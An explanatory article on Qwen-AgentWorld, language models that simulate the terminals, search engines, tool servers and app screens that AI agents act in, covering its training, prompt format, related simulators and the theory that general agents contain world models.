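# Qwen-AgentWorld: language models trained to simulate the environments AI agents work in

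## What Qwen released in June 2026, and the background

Qwen-AgentWorld is a pair of large language models that imitate the computer systems in which AI agents work. Qwen, the AI model team of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, described them in a paper of 23 June 2026 and announced them the next day. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running terminal commands or web searches, and reading the results. Given an action and everything that came before it, Qwen-AgentWorld writes the text that the terminal or search engine would have returned. Qwen calls this kind of system a language world model. The team wanted to know how accurate these imitations can become, and whether agents improve by practising inside them or by learning to make the same kind of predictions themselves.

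### The release

The first evidence about the models comes from the people who built them. Qwen's model card, the documentation page for the 35B model, lists their paper as *Qwen-AgentWorld: Language World Models for General Agents*, with Yuxin Zuo as first author. The full author list has 17 core contributors (with Fei Huang and Jianhong Tu as project leads), 15 further contributors, and one external adviser, Ning Ding of Tsinghua University.

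The formal announcement followed on 24 June, according to *千问发布原生语言世界模型Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a notice from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经). On the same day, Qwen published AgentWorldBench, a benchmark of 2,170 prediction problems, each paired with the output of a real system. In the announcement, Qwen presented Qwen-AgentWorld as the first "native" language world model. In the model card, Qwen makes the narrower claim that no earlier language world model covered seven kinds of environment at once: tool servers, search engines, terminals, code repositories, Android phones, websites and desktop computers.

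The two models' names give their sizes. Qwen-AgentWorld-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts during training, and uses about 3 billion of them on each token (a word or a piece of one). The "A" stands for active. The model uses a mixture-of-experts design, which divides part of each layer into many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. The 35B model has 256 experts and uses nine for each token, eight that the network selects and one that always runs. The larger model, Qwen-AgentWorld-397B-A17B, has 397 billion parameters and activates 17 billion. Digital Watch's *Qwen3.5 debuts with hybrid architecture and expanded multimodal capabilities* gives the same figures for the general-purpose Qwen3.5 model it is built on.

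Total parameters determine how much memory a model needs, while active parameters roughly determine the computation per token. At two bytes per parameter, a common storage format, the smaller model needs about 70 gigabytes and the larger one nearly 800. Both figures exclude memory for the interaction history, which is long for this kind of model. The 35B model accepts up to 262,144 tokens of input and output together, and Qwen advises operators to allow for at least 128,000.

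Alibaba openly released only the 35B weights and AgentWorldBench, according to 智东西's *开源！阿里甩出首个语言世界模型，能造智能体环境* (2026), published by the technology outlet Zhidx on the day of the announcement. IT之家's *阿里千问发布首个原生语言世界模型Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the news site IT Home, says the model and the benchmark are available on Hugging Face and ModelScope, two sites for sharing AI models, but doesn't distinguish between the sizes. There is no sign that Alibaba has since released the weights of the 397B version it also described. Qwen's model card and its instructions for running the model cover the 35B version.

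According to SourcePulse's *Qwen-AgentWorld by QwenLM*, a third-party summary of the code repository, the models and the benchmark are both under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. A compressed version of the 35B model on the hosting platform FriendliAI carries a notice that it inherits Apache 2.0 from the original. Both statements are second-hand, so the licence file itself is a safer source for anyone who wants to build a product on the weights.

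The repository also holds instruction templates for all seven kinds of environment and the scripts for running AgentWorldBench. Outside groups can therefore measure the 35B model's accuracy if they pay for access to the OpenAI model that Qwen used as the judge. Repeating the experiments on agents is harder, because Qwen used the 397B model as the simulator in several of them and started many of the agents from internal Qwen3.5 checkpoints (saved states of a model partway through its development) that it did not release.

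On AgentWorldBench, the 397B model narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scoring 58.71 out of 100 against 58.25. The ranking dates from June 2026, and newer models have since superseded all the competitors, which also included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qwen's own baselines, from its 3.5 and 3.6 series, are also outdated, because Alibaba had released Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B by August, as described in *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

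### How an agent and its environment interact

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a program no longer starts. The agent might begin with the command `ls -la /home/user/project/`, which lists the files in a folder and is also the sample request on Qwen's model card. The command is the action. The environment is whatever receives the action, here a Linux machine, which reads its disk and prints the names, sizes and dates of the files. That printed text is the observation. The agent reads it, notices a file named `server.log`, and issues another action, `cat server.log`, to display the contents. The loop continues until the agent finishes the task or runs out of steps.

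When Qwen-AgentWorld takes the machine's place, it receives the text of the command and writes a plausible listing for such a folder, without running the command or reading a disk. If the operator has described the folder in advance, the listing should match the description. Qwen's sample request has no such description, so the model must make the files up. Its later output then has to be consistent with those files. For example, `server.log` needs contents that suit its stated size, and if the agent deletes the file, it should be missing from the next listing. An error at one step also becomes part of the history from which the model predicts the following steps.

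Researchers use the term "policy" for a system that takes the history and chooses the next action, and "world model" for one that takes the history and an action and predicts the next observation. An ordinary agent is a policy, and it may be a good one without ever writing down what it expects a command to return. A model might also correctly predict that a deletion command will print nothing, but be no help in deciding whether to run it.

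A recorded session can be used to train either a policy or a world model. Developers train a policy on the agent's half of the record. For its world model, Qwen removed the agent's private reasoning and reversed the usual chat roles, so that the agent's actions appear as user messages and the environment's responses as assistant replies. Qwen calls a record in this form an environment trajectory. Even phones, websites and desktops appear in it as text, through markup that describes what is on the screen. The public 35B checkpoint accordingly contains only language-model weights, as Qwen's instructions for running it note, although the architecture still defines a visual component.

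### The three training stages

Both models were further trained from Qwen3.5, Alibaba's general-purpose series, so descriptions of them as "trained from scratch" are wrong. According to its model card, the smaller model started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base. In the paper, the team treats Qwen3.5-397B-A17B as the base of the larger one. *Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models is Shaped by Human Language* (2026) dates the public release of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to 24 February 2026, though sources differ by a day. That is about four months before the release of the world model based on it.

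The word "native" probably contributed to the mistake. Qwen uses it to mean that predicting environments was a training goal from the continued pre-training stage onward, rather than an adaptation of a finished general model. Zhidx left out "continued" and wrote "from the pre-training stage", but the original pre-training had already taken place before Qwen introduced this goal.

**Continued pre-training (CPT)** takes a language model that has already learned to predict the next token across a large body of text and trains it the same way on new material. Qwen used environment trajectories, drawn from a collection of more than 10 million, and specialist texts on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and cybersecurity. The specialist texts provide knowledge that the trajectories may lack. For example, simulating a hospital's information system requires medical facts that recordings of terminal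 sessions are unlikely to contain.

In **supervised fine-tuning (SFT)**, the model imitates a much smaller set of examples selected for quality. Qwen kept 7,094 of 10,250 candidate trajectories. Each has written reasoning before the predicted observation, which teaches the model to work through what an action would do before answering.

In the **reinforcement learning (RL)** stage, the model makes its own prediction instead of copying an example. A scoring procedure rates the prediction, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Most of Qwen's score came from a second language model acting as a judge. The rest came from small programs that checked whether the answer was correct for part of the data.

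Qwen uses reinforcement learning to improve both the simulator's predictions and agents' actions. An agent's score depends on whether it accomplishes its task, so it needs somewhere to attempt the task.

### The shortage of places to practise

An agent in training makes a very large number of attempts. One of Qwen's experiments used about 4,000 environments, and each attempt could last up to 50 exchanges. With real software, every attempt needs a machine in a known starting state, enough isolation that a bad command does no damage, and a way to reset everything afterwards. Someone also has to write a check for whether the agent succeeded.

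Live services are even harder to work with. When Qwen cleaned its recordings of websites, phones and desktops, it discarded sessions in which state files were missing, pages returned errors, or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to block automated visitors) got in the way. It also removed steps where nothing on the screen changed, typically because the system or the network was slow. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (Zhaoyang Wang, Qianhui Wu and colleagues, 2026), which Microsoft Research shared in October, argues that learning directly in real computer systems is difficult to scale and can bring substantial security risks, and it also proposes synthetic environments.

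In the blog post that accompanied the release, as reported by 智东西, Qwen said the main purpose of the simulator was to make general agents more capable, not to cut costs or replace real environments. The claim about costs is believable, at least for simple environments. A real machine can list the files in a folder for almost nothing, whereas Qwen-AgentWorld reasons at length before it answers, and Qwen recommends allowing 32,768 tokens of output for most queries. The simulator could be cheaper than an expensive commercial service.

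The team wants simulation to provide conditions that real environments cannot offer, or offer too rarely for an agent to learn from. A written instruction can make the simulated tool server fail occasionally, or return only part of a result so that the agent has to ask again. It can also set up a fictional world. In one of Qwen's examples, set in 2030, 430 people have migrated to Mars, and the simulated search results, news articles and population records are consistent with that. An agent has to search for the answer in that world because it cannot have learned it in earlier training.

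The same blog post calls interaction with real environments the gold standard for ensuring that agents behave reliably, and describes world models as a complement to it. This is in slight tension with the official introduction reproduced by IT之家, in which Qwen claims that controlled simulation trains agents significantly better than real environments alone. Both could be true, since practice under deliberately difficult conditions might teach an agent more than ordinary practice, while the real system remains the only trustworthy test of the result. But the paper directly compares the two kinds of training only on web search, which is narrow evidence for such a general claim.

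### Two uses for one kind of prediction

Qwen studied two ways to use a world model. In the first, Qwen-AgentWorld simulates the environment and a separate model is trained to act in it. The simulator is used only during training, so the approach succeeds only if what the agent learned in simulation also works on real systems. If the simulator is too forgiving or consistently makes the same errors, the agent could learn to rely on behaviour that no real terminal has.

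In the second, developers train a model to predict observations and then use the same model as an agent, hoping it will consider what a command is likely to return before issuing it. The agent acts in a real environment rather than a simulated one, so its predictions only have to be good enough to improve its choice of action, not to stand in for a whole computer.

For this second set of experiments, the team used an internal 35B Qwen3.5 checkpoint that had been through general fine-tuning but no world-model training. They trained it with reinforcement learning on prediction alone, then tested it on agent tasks without any further training. This is a different model from Qwen-AgentWorld, the simulator whose weights are publicly available.

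## What a language world model is, and how it differs from earlier simulators

Both uses rest on the same prediction, the text that an environment returns after an action. Qwen writes this prediction as a formula:

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = f_\theta(c,\ o_{\le t},\ a_{\le t})$$

- $t$ is the number of the current turn.
- $a_{\le t}$ stands for all the agent's actions, up to and including the current one.
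- $o_{\le t}$ stands for every observation the agent has received so far.
- $c$ is the system prompt, a text at the start of the conversation that describes the environment.
- $f_\theta$ is the language model, and $\theta$ its parameters.
- $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ is the predicted observation. Without the hat, $o_{t+1}$ is what the real environment returned, which serves as the training target.

The model assigns probabilities to possible continuations, and the software that runs it draws from them at random. Two runs with identical histories can therefore produce different file listings, even though the notation suggests a function with one fixed output for each input. Qwen recommends a temperature of 0.6, which favours the likelier continuations but still leaves some randomness.

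### A simulator without a stored state

The formula has no symbol for the state of the computer, which is the content of its disk and memory, most of which never appears on a screen. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard mathematical treatment. A transition function takes the hidden state and the action and gives the next hidden state, and a separate observation function gives the part that the agent sees. When a deletion command succeeds, for example, the disk changes but the terminal prints nothing.

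Qwen-AgentWorld's formula maps text directly to text. If the agent deletes a file at turn 3 and lists the folder at turn 40, the only record of the deletion is the text of turn 3.

Li, Wang and colleagues published nearly the same formula in *From Word to World* (2025), half a year before Qwen. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the description of a room may leave out what is inside a closed drawer, but a simulator has to produce something when the agent opens it. The team therefore gave the simulator a fuller description of the starting situation than the agent receives. Their formula also outputs a reward, which is 1 if the agent has completed its task and 0 otherwise. Qwen's formula covers only observations, so anyone who trains an agent in the simulator has to supply a separate test of success.

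### The five parts of the system prompt

Qwen-AgentWorld puts hidden information in the system prompt, the $c$ in the formula. The prompt can have up to five parts, which the paper illustrates with an example for a simulated Linux terminal.

Qwen first gives the model a task description, instructing it to act as a terminal simulator and predict the exact output of whatever the agent types. The action space comes next, which lists what the agent can send. Here an action consists of keystrokes and a duration, so the agent can press Control-C to interrupt a program, or send no keys and wait three seconds.

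The third part, the initial state, describes the machine before the agent acts: Ubuntu 22.04.3, Python 3.10.12, 16 GB of memory, and a 64 GB disk with 41 GB free. The fourth part is a set of demonstrations, here eight sample turns. In the first, the agent starts copying a code repository and the terminal prints one line of acknowledgement. In the second, the agent only waits, and the progress messages arrive. The model can learn from these two turns that a slow command spreads its output over several turns.

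The simulation instruction comes last and makes controlled simulation possible. The example specifies a machine with CUDA 11.8 drivers (software for running programs on Nvidia chips) and only 2 GB of free disk space. When the agent tries to install version 2.1.0 of the machine-learning library torch, the download should reach 100%, but the installation should then fail while unpacking `libtorch_cuda.so`, with the error "No space left on device". The instruction also specifies what the agent should find if it investigates, so that the evidence fits the failure. `pip cache list` should still show the downloaded package, and `df -h`, which reports disk usage, should show the temporary folder as completely full.

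This instruction contradicts the initial state, which gave the machine 41 GB of free space, but the model should follow the instruction. The instruction is also internally inconsistent, because the download finishes and yet the saved file is "partially downloaded". A real machine with that much free space would probably have completed the installation, so the correct output, the failure the operator asked for, is not accurate in the ordinary sense.

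Two of the prompt's five parts, the initial state and the simulation instruction, are optional, and Qwen fills them in separately for each recorded session. The other three are mostly the same for every session in a domain, except that tool servers and code repositories need their own lists of tools. For search, the simulation instruction contains the agent's question and the correct answer, along with an order not to reveal the answer. The simulator therefore has information that the agent must find by acting.

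### The seven kinds of environment

All seven domains use this format. MCP (Model Context Protocol), in the first row, is a common standard through which agents call external tools. The last column uses Qwen's labels for what each domain exercises.

| Domain | What the agent sends | What the model writes back | Main skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP (tool servers) | A tool call in JSON, a structured text format | The tool's response, such as file contents or database records | Factual world knowledge |
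| Search | A web search, or a request for a page's text | Search results or page text | Factual world knowledge |
| Software engineering (SWE) | Commands that read files, edit them or run programs | The tool's output, including file contents and changes | Reasoning about code execution |
| Terminal | Shell commands and keystrokes | Printed output and the next command prompt | Long-context causal reasoning |
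| Android | Touches, swipes and typing | The elements on the screen and the app's state | Visual state reasoning |
| Web | Clicks, typing and navigation | The elements on the page and the browser's state | Visual state reasoning |
| OS (desktop) | Mouse and keyboard input | The elements on the screen and the state of windows and apps | Visual state reasoning |

The labels fit some examples better than others. In one of Qwen's software-engineering examples, the agent runs a Python script, and the model has to reason about the code to predict that an array will exceed the machine's memory, then write the resulting error report. But in its tool-server example, the agent asks a Notion database for equipment marked "Expired" or "To be returned", and the model writes a set of matching records with serial numbers and vendors. General knowledge helps little there, since the model mainly has to apply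 the filter correctly and reproduce Notion's record format.

Qwen also distinguishes stateful environments, such as terminals and desktops, which the agent can change, from stateless ones such as search, where a query doesn't alter the web. Being stateless doesn't make search easier to simulate, because the pages behind a real search engine are a vast hidden state, and little of it appears in the conversation.

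For websites and desktops, the markup that represents a screen is an accessibility tree, a structured list of the buttons, labels and input fields that browsers and operating systems provide for screen-reading software. Android has a similar format called a view hierarchy. In Qwen's illustrations, the model writes the next screen as HTML, the markup language of web pages, and other software renders it as an image. For instance, when the agent taps "Buy Now" in a shopping app, the model writes the markup for a checkout panel.

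"Visual state reasoning" here means reasoning about a description of a screen. The description can record that a box is ticked or a menu is open, but it loses much of what a photograph shows. In one task from *Agent World Model in the Wild*, the agent must order a surge protector and choose between two with the same number of outlets, rating and cord length. Only their appearance shows which one has the required white body and digital display. A text simulator could describe both products in words, but the task would then test reading instead of vision. Qwen lists adding screenshots as future work.

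### What the history determines

The definition is easiest to test on awkward cases, by asking what a perfect simulator would print.

If the agent displays a file it wrote five turns ago, the contents are in the history and only one answer is right. If the file existed before the session began, and neither the prompt nor any earlier output reveals its contents, no simulator could recover them. The best it can do is make up contents that are plausible for such a machine. How much the simulator has to guess depends on the prompt. If the prompt doesn't describe the machine, the version number of the gcc compiler is a guess, but in the terminal example above it has to be 11.4.0, because the initial state includes that number.

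Some outputs can be worked out from the history even though they never appeared in it. The command `wc -c` prints the number of bytes in a file. In one of Qwen's examples, the file's contents had appeared several turns earlier, so the count could be worked out from them. Counting characters is hard for language models because they process text in tokens rather than single characters. Qwen-AgentWorld counted the characters one by one in its written reasoning, including the line breaks, and got the correct total of 53.

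In a longer example, a web server never started because Node.js, the software it needed, was missing. The agent requests a page from the server and pipes the result into a program that formats JSON. Nothing is listening at that address, and the agent has switched off the request tool's error messages, so the formatter receives empty input and prints its own error. The model has to follow all of these steps to predict that error.

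When a program picks a random number without a fixed starting point, a simulator can return any value in the right range. The Python command `np.random.seed(42)` fixes the starting point, so every later number follows by exact arithmetic and a real machine would print the same values each time. That arithmetic is far too long to carry out in written reasoning, although a model may have memorised the first few values for a popular seed like 42. In the example that Qwen describes, the model's reasoning identified this limit, and its output had the right format but not the right values. Qwen calls such values unknowable, but the seed fully determines them, and an agent whose next step depends on the actual number would go wrong.

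Cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints computed from a file's contents, raise the same difficulty, but a simulator can at least follow the rule that identical files have identical hashes. Qwen reports cases in which the model did so.

The history of an interaction does little to determine what a live search will return, because the results depend on what is on the web that day and how the search engine ranks it. Qwen-AgentWorld follows one query, about the 2014 film *Big Eyes*, through reinforcement learning. After 100 training steps, the model invented a web address on the film site IMDb with the title number tt2333444. After 200 steps, the number was tt2988794, the sources appeared in a more natural order, and the summaries were closer to the real ones. The address had become more realistic but not necessarily correct. A well-formed title number can belong to another film or to none,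 and an agent that opened the page inside the simulation would not find this out.

The formula covers all these cases if one reads it as a probability distribution. A perfect model would put all its probability on one text when the history determines the output, and spread it over many texts when it doesn't. In the second case, a single sample would rarely match what the real machine printed, so counting every mismatch as an error would penalise a simulator for failing to predict details that the history doesn't determine.

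Qwen's scoring rules require content that follows from the session, such as a file the agent wrote earlier, to match the real output exactly. Content that was already on the machine only has to be plausible and in the right format. So do details such as process numbers, where a simulated 42731 is as acceptable as the real 18204. The rules are stricter for search, where facts and sources that appear in the real results must match. The search score therefore depends heavily on how much of the web the model has memorized.

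Once the agent has seen invented content, the model's later answers must be consistent with it. In another Notion example, the model answered nine calls in a row, using the same user identifier throughout and linking each block of text to the correct page, with about 20 fields per block. Qwen describes this as a database held in the model's context. This description fits as long as the model reads its earlier answers correctly, but nothing enforces consistency as a real database would.

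### Video and latent-space world models

The best-known world models predict images or lists of numbers rather than text. Dreamer 4, by Hafner and colleagues (2025), belongs to a family of systems that, in Qwen's summary, train agents entirely inside a learned simulator. A latent-space model compresses what it observes into a list of numbers, called a latent representation, and predicts the next list, while a video model generates images. The survey by Li, Jin and colleagues sorts learned simulators by what they predict into pixel-level, latent-level and word-level models. Qwen-AgentWorld, which predicts text, is a word-level model.

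All of them let an agent practise inside a prediction, but they differ in which errors matter. Successive video frames mostly resemble each other, and a slightly wrong shade of grey seldom changes what an agent should do. In a terminal, one command can replace everything on the screen, and a single character can separate success from failure. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of text simulators, add that text is ambiguous, that its changes depend on background knowledge, and that there is rarely a single correct next state. The advantage of text is that a language-model agent can use a predicted observation directly, and people can read, check and edit it, whereas a list of latent numbers is opaque to them.

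Alibaba Cloud's similarly named *Qwen-RobotWorld* describes a simulator for robots, trained on 8.6 million pairs of video and text. The simulator accepts instructions in ordinary language for more than 20 kinds of robot body, but its output is video.

### Environments written as code

A language model can also write an environment once, as a program in which the agent then practises. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, built 1,000 environments this way, four months before Qwen's release. Starting from a short description of, for example, an online shop, a language model writes ten tasks a user might have. It then writes a database that can support those tasks, sample data to fill it, tools that read and change it, and checks for whether the agent has completed each task. The average environment has 35 tools and almost 2,000 lines of code. Using GPT-5 to write the programs,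 a hundred environments cost about $57.

When an agent calls one of these tools, ordinary code runs on the database and returns the result. The database holds the state that is missing from Qwen's formula, so an order placed at turn 3 is still there at turn 40. Wang and colleagues compare their system to a learned world model, but one built from code instead of "neural dynamics". They criticise simulation by language models as unreliable, because the models hallucinate, and expensive, because every step may need a call to a large model.

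The point about cost applies to Qwen-AgentWorld, which writes out its reasoning before each observation. The point about reliability applies less well, because Wang and colleagues were writing before Qwen-AgentWorld existed and were mainly describing general models prompted to play an environment. Generated programs have faults too. To save money, Wang and colleagues tolerated errors of up to 10% at each stage of construction. They also had a language model make the final judgment of whether an agent had succeeded, because rigid checks sometimes got this wrong. Still, a developer can find and permanently fix a bug in a program, which isn't possible with a neural network's occasional errors.

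*Agent World Model in the Wild*, or WildAWM, extends the approach to a whole personal computer, with websites, tool servers and local files. A coding agent invents a person and writes several days of their activity as programs that fill the databases and folders. The team keeps a day's result only if two independent runs of the program produce the same state. Qwen-AgentWorld might not pass such a test at its recommended settings, because it samples its answers and stores no state to compare.

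Code-based simulators also have limits. Wang and colleagues chose applications built around a database, such as shops and customer records, and avoided sites that mainly provide content, such as news and encyclopedias. The Qwen team argues that its method "trades determinism for generality" and can simulate things that are impractical to program, such as search engines and real-world tool servers. This is convincing for search engines but only partly for tool servers, because *Agent World Model* consists of a thousand working tool servers, although they represent invented services rather than existing ones. In their survey of text simulators, Li and colleagues recommend code wherever someone can write down the rules, and language models for open-ended behaviour. They describe combinations of the two as underexplored.

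The same survey classes both approaches as "text world models", which is partly why their names are easy to confuse. Agent World Model and WildAWM are executable programs. According to Qwen, the nearly 2,000 environments in Agent-World (Dong and colleagues, 2026) are too. Agent-World is a separate project from Qwen's AgentWorld. The Code World Model (CWM) is a neural network that predicts what code will do when it runs, whereas Code World Models, in the plural, are game simulators that a language model has written in Python.

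### Earlier language-model simulators

The use of language models as environments predates Qwen-AgentWorld. In 2023 work covered in the survey by Li and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 where objects were likely to be in a house and used the answers to plan. In 2024, Ruoyao Wang and colleagues tested language models as simulators of text games and, according to Qwen's summary, found them unreliable without special training. WebDreamer, from the same year, used GPT-4o to describe the page that a click would lead to, so that a web agent could compare its options before choosing one.

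Researchers then began to replace environments during training and to train models specifically for prediction. ZeroSearch, by Hao Sun and colleagues (May 2025), replaced the search engine with a language model, which removed the need for an outside search service. Simia and DreamGym took a similar approach to other kinds of task. CWM, by Copet and colleagues (2025), is a 32-billion-parameter model that went through a further pre-training stage on 5 trillion tokens, which included recordings of code running in Python interpreters and on isolated test machines.

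*From Word to World* followed in December 2025 and directly compared prompting with training. Li and colleagues measured how often a model predicted the next state of a text environment exactly. In ALFWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 77% of the time after seeing three examples, while a much smaller 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 99.9% after fine-tuning on recorded sessions. On StableToolBench, a collection of tool calls with open-ended answers, none of the prompted models matched a single response exactly, while the fine-tuned model matched 49%.

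Part of the gap between 99.9% and 49% comes from how much of the correct response can be worked out from the simulator's input. In ALFWorld, the input included a complete description of the starting state, so almost everything could be worked out from it. An unfamiliar tool's response may depend on data the simulator doesn't receive. On the same tool calls, the fine-tuned model scored 79% by a looser measure, word overlap with the real response.

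The closest predecessor is WebWorld, which Xiao and colleagues released in February 2026. Five of its ten authors also worked on Qwen-AgentWorld. According to the survey of text simulators, the team collected 1.06 million sessions from real websites and trained a 32-billion-parameter model on them. They then taught it to reason before predicting, using written reasoning that made up only 0.09% of the data. Qwen-AgentWorld's training follows a similar sequence but uses more than 10 million recordings from seven domains.

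### What "first" and "native" mean

Language world models existed before Qwen-AgentWorld, so a Zhidx headline was wrong to call it the first. Qwen's narrower claim, that it is the first to cover seven domains in one model, is reasonable, because none of the earlier systems described here does so. The paper's version of the claim also includes long written reasoning.

Each of these features had appeared in an earlier system, however. CWM had learned to predict environments during a pre-training stage, and WebWorld had reasoned before predicting. Qwen describes RLVR-World, an earlier system by Jialong Wu and colleagues, as a unified model for text, web and video that used reinforcement learning. Qwen combined these features and covered a wider range of environments, so an operator can run one model for a terminal, a phone and a search engine instead of maintaining a separate simulator for each.

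Qwen calls a world model "native" if it was trained to predict how environments respond from the continued pre-training stage onward. Starting from a base model, one without the usual fine-tuning for conversation, isn't enough. In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues also started from base models, but they went directly to fine-tuning on recorded sessions. By Qwen's standard, CWM was native too, but only in the domain of running code.

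To justify starting early, Qwen cites a 2026 study by Cheng Qian and colleagues, which found that current agents make poor use of a world model offered as a separate tool. This finding supports building prediction into the agent itself, but it is less relevant to building a stand-alone simulator. Comparisons between training methods are needed to tell whether starting early makes the simulator more accurate.

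## The argument that a general agent needs a world model

In the introduction to its paper, Qwen cites a theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models and do not merely benefit from them. The theorem is from *General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an agent can behave intelligently by looking and reacting, without an internal representation of its surroundings. A coding agent can often work this way, since running `ls` is easier than predicting what it will print. Richens and colleagues asked whether an agent without a world model could also succeed at a wide range of long tasks, and they proved that, under certain assumptions, it could not.

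### What the theorem assumes and proves

The environment in the theorem is a controlled Markov process, meaning that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. These probabilities never change. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent sees the full current state and follows a deterministic policy, so it always takes the same action given the same history and goal.

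Richens and colleagues define a world model as a set of estimates, with limited error, of the probability that a given action leads from one given state to another.

The simplest goals require a certain state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. They can form a sequence, such as eventually restarting the server, finding it running at the next step, and then eventually restarting it again. A goal can also consist of several alternative sequences, and the agent has to complete only one of them. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

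The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal $\psi$ up to depth $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best chance that any policy could achieve:

$$P(\text{success at } \psi \mid \pi) \ \ge\ (1-\delta)\ \max_{\pi'} P(\text{success at } \psi \mid \pi')$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\delta$ is its failure rate. If the best possible agent succeeds half the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 45% of the time.

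The theorem's conclusion is that the policy alone determines an estimate $\hat{p}$ of every such transition probability $p$, and that the error is limited:

$$|\hat{p}-p| \ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2\,p\,(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}$$

The bound tightens as the agent handles deeper goals or fails less often. For a transition with probability 0.7, the error in the recovered probability is at most about 0.05 when $n=201$ and $\delta=0.1$, and at most about 0.15 even when $\delta=0.9$.

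The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. At a depth of 21, even for a perfect agent, the bound allows an error of about 0.03 on an event with probability 0.01, which is three times the probability. A competent agent may therefore know little about how often an unusual fault occurs.

The result also depends on the goals having several steps. An agent that only has to reach the right state in the next step needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's choices do not narrow the range of possible transition probabilities.

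### How a choice reveals a probability

The proof gives a method for extracting the estimates. Suppose restarting a certain server works 70% of the time. A researcher who doesn't know this figure gives the agent a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can start with action A and have at most $k$ of the next ten restarts succeed, or start with action B and have more than $k$ succeed. The researcher repeats this with different values of $k$ and records only the first action.

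| $k$ | Chance of winning after A | Chance of winning after B | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | B |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | B |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | A |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | A |

An optimal agent switches from B to A at $k=7$, and seven divided by ten gives an estimate of 0.7. The estimate matches the true probability exactly only because of the numbers chosen here. An agent would also switch at 7 if the true probability were anywhere between about 0.65 and 0.74. More restarts narrow this range but make the goal deeper. Ten restarts need a depth of 21, because each restart takes two sub-goals and the first action takes one more.

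An imperfect agent may switch at a different point. With $\delta=0.4$, it may still choose B at $k=7$, because B's 38% chance of winning is more than 60% of the best available chance. It would then switch at 8, giving an estimate of 0.8. The researcher can repeat this for every state, action and outcome to recover the whole transition function without looking inside the agent.

The recovered figure is the true probability because the theorem assumes that the agent actually performs well. If an agent acted on a mistaken belief that the probability for restarts was 0.5, it would switch at 5 and reveal that estimate instead. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers an agent's subjective model if its choices are nearly optimal according to that model.

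The researchers tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 steps of random behaviour and 0.034 for agents that had learned from 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but good average performance was enough for the method to work. However, these agents had learned an explicit model and used it to plan. The extraction procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment shows that the method can recover an existing model, but it doesn't show that agents trained purely as policies develop one.

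### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem assumes that an agent chooses its actions deterministically and sees the full state of its environment. But language agents usually choose their actions partly at random, and a terminal shows them little of what is on the disk. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to both conditions.

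For agents that act partly at random, the extended theorem requires $\delta$ to be below one half. In the server example, an agent that tossed a coin to choose between A and B would win half the time for every value of $k$. That is at least half of the best possible chance, so the agent would satisfy the performance bound at $\delta=0.5$ even though its choices would contain no information about the server.

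The extension to hidden states is more surprising, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that can't tell where it is can act at random until it has restarted the server enough times. The only decision that matters is its first action, and to get that right it has to know how often restarts work.

Cifuentes acknowledges that the result depends heavily on how the goals are defined. The goals refer to the true state of the environment, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. If they referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result. Defining goals by the true state is fairly realistic for language agents, since an automatic test can check whether a server is actually running. Assuming no deadline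 is unrealistic, because agents normally have a limited number of steps.

Another extension is closer to what Qwen-AgentWorld does. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) assumes that the environment can return to its starting point, as a training sandbox does. It shows that an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a model of what it will observe, rather than of the hidden states. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that an agent needs a world model and some memory of what it has inferred even to perform well on average, rather than at every goal.

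Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, show a limit of this argument for agents that are less than optimal and base each choice only on the current state and the goal. For any failure rate below 100%, such an agent will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal, so no single agent of this kind could provide the arbitrarily accurate model that the bound of Richens and colleagues guarantees as goal depth grows. Lu and colleagues instead guarantee accuracy for the individual transitions on which the agent demonstrably performs well. A web agent might have an accurate model of logging in and submitting an order, but a completely wrong model of pages that its tasks never depend on.

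### From the theorem to training on prediction

Qwen doesn't set out its argument formally, but it amounts to this:

1. An agent that succeeds across a wide range of tasks must contain a world model.
2. Researchers have trained language agents almost entirely as policies.
3. Explicitly training agents to predict their environments should therefore improve them.

The claim that general agents contain world models is well supported for the environments in the theorem, but real computer systems differ from them. The theorem assumes that probabilities are fixed, but search results change from day to day. It also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, but an agent that deletes the only copy of a file cannot return to the earlier state. Looking ahead seems most valuable when an action is irreversible, and Qwen-AgentWorld lists irreversible operations among its reasons for simulating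 environments. The proof therefore doesn't cover the agents Qwen-AgentWorld is meant to improve, though they may still need a world model. The theorem is better understood as an idealised case that makes the claim plausible.

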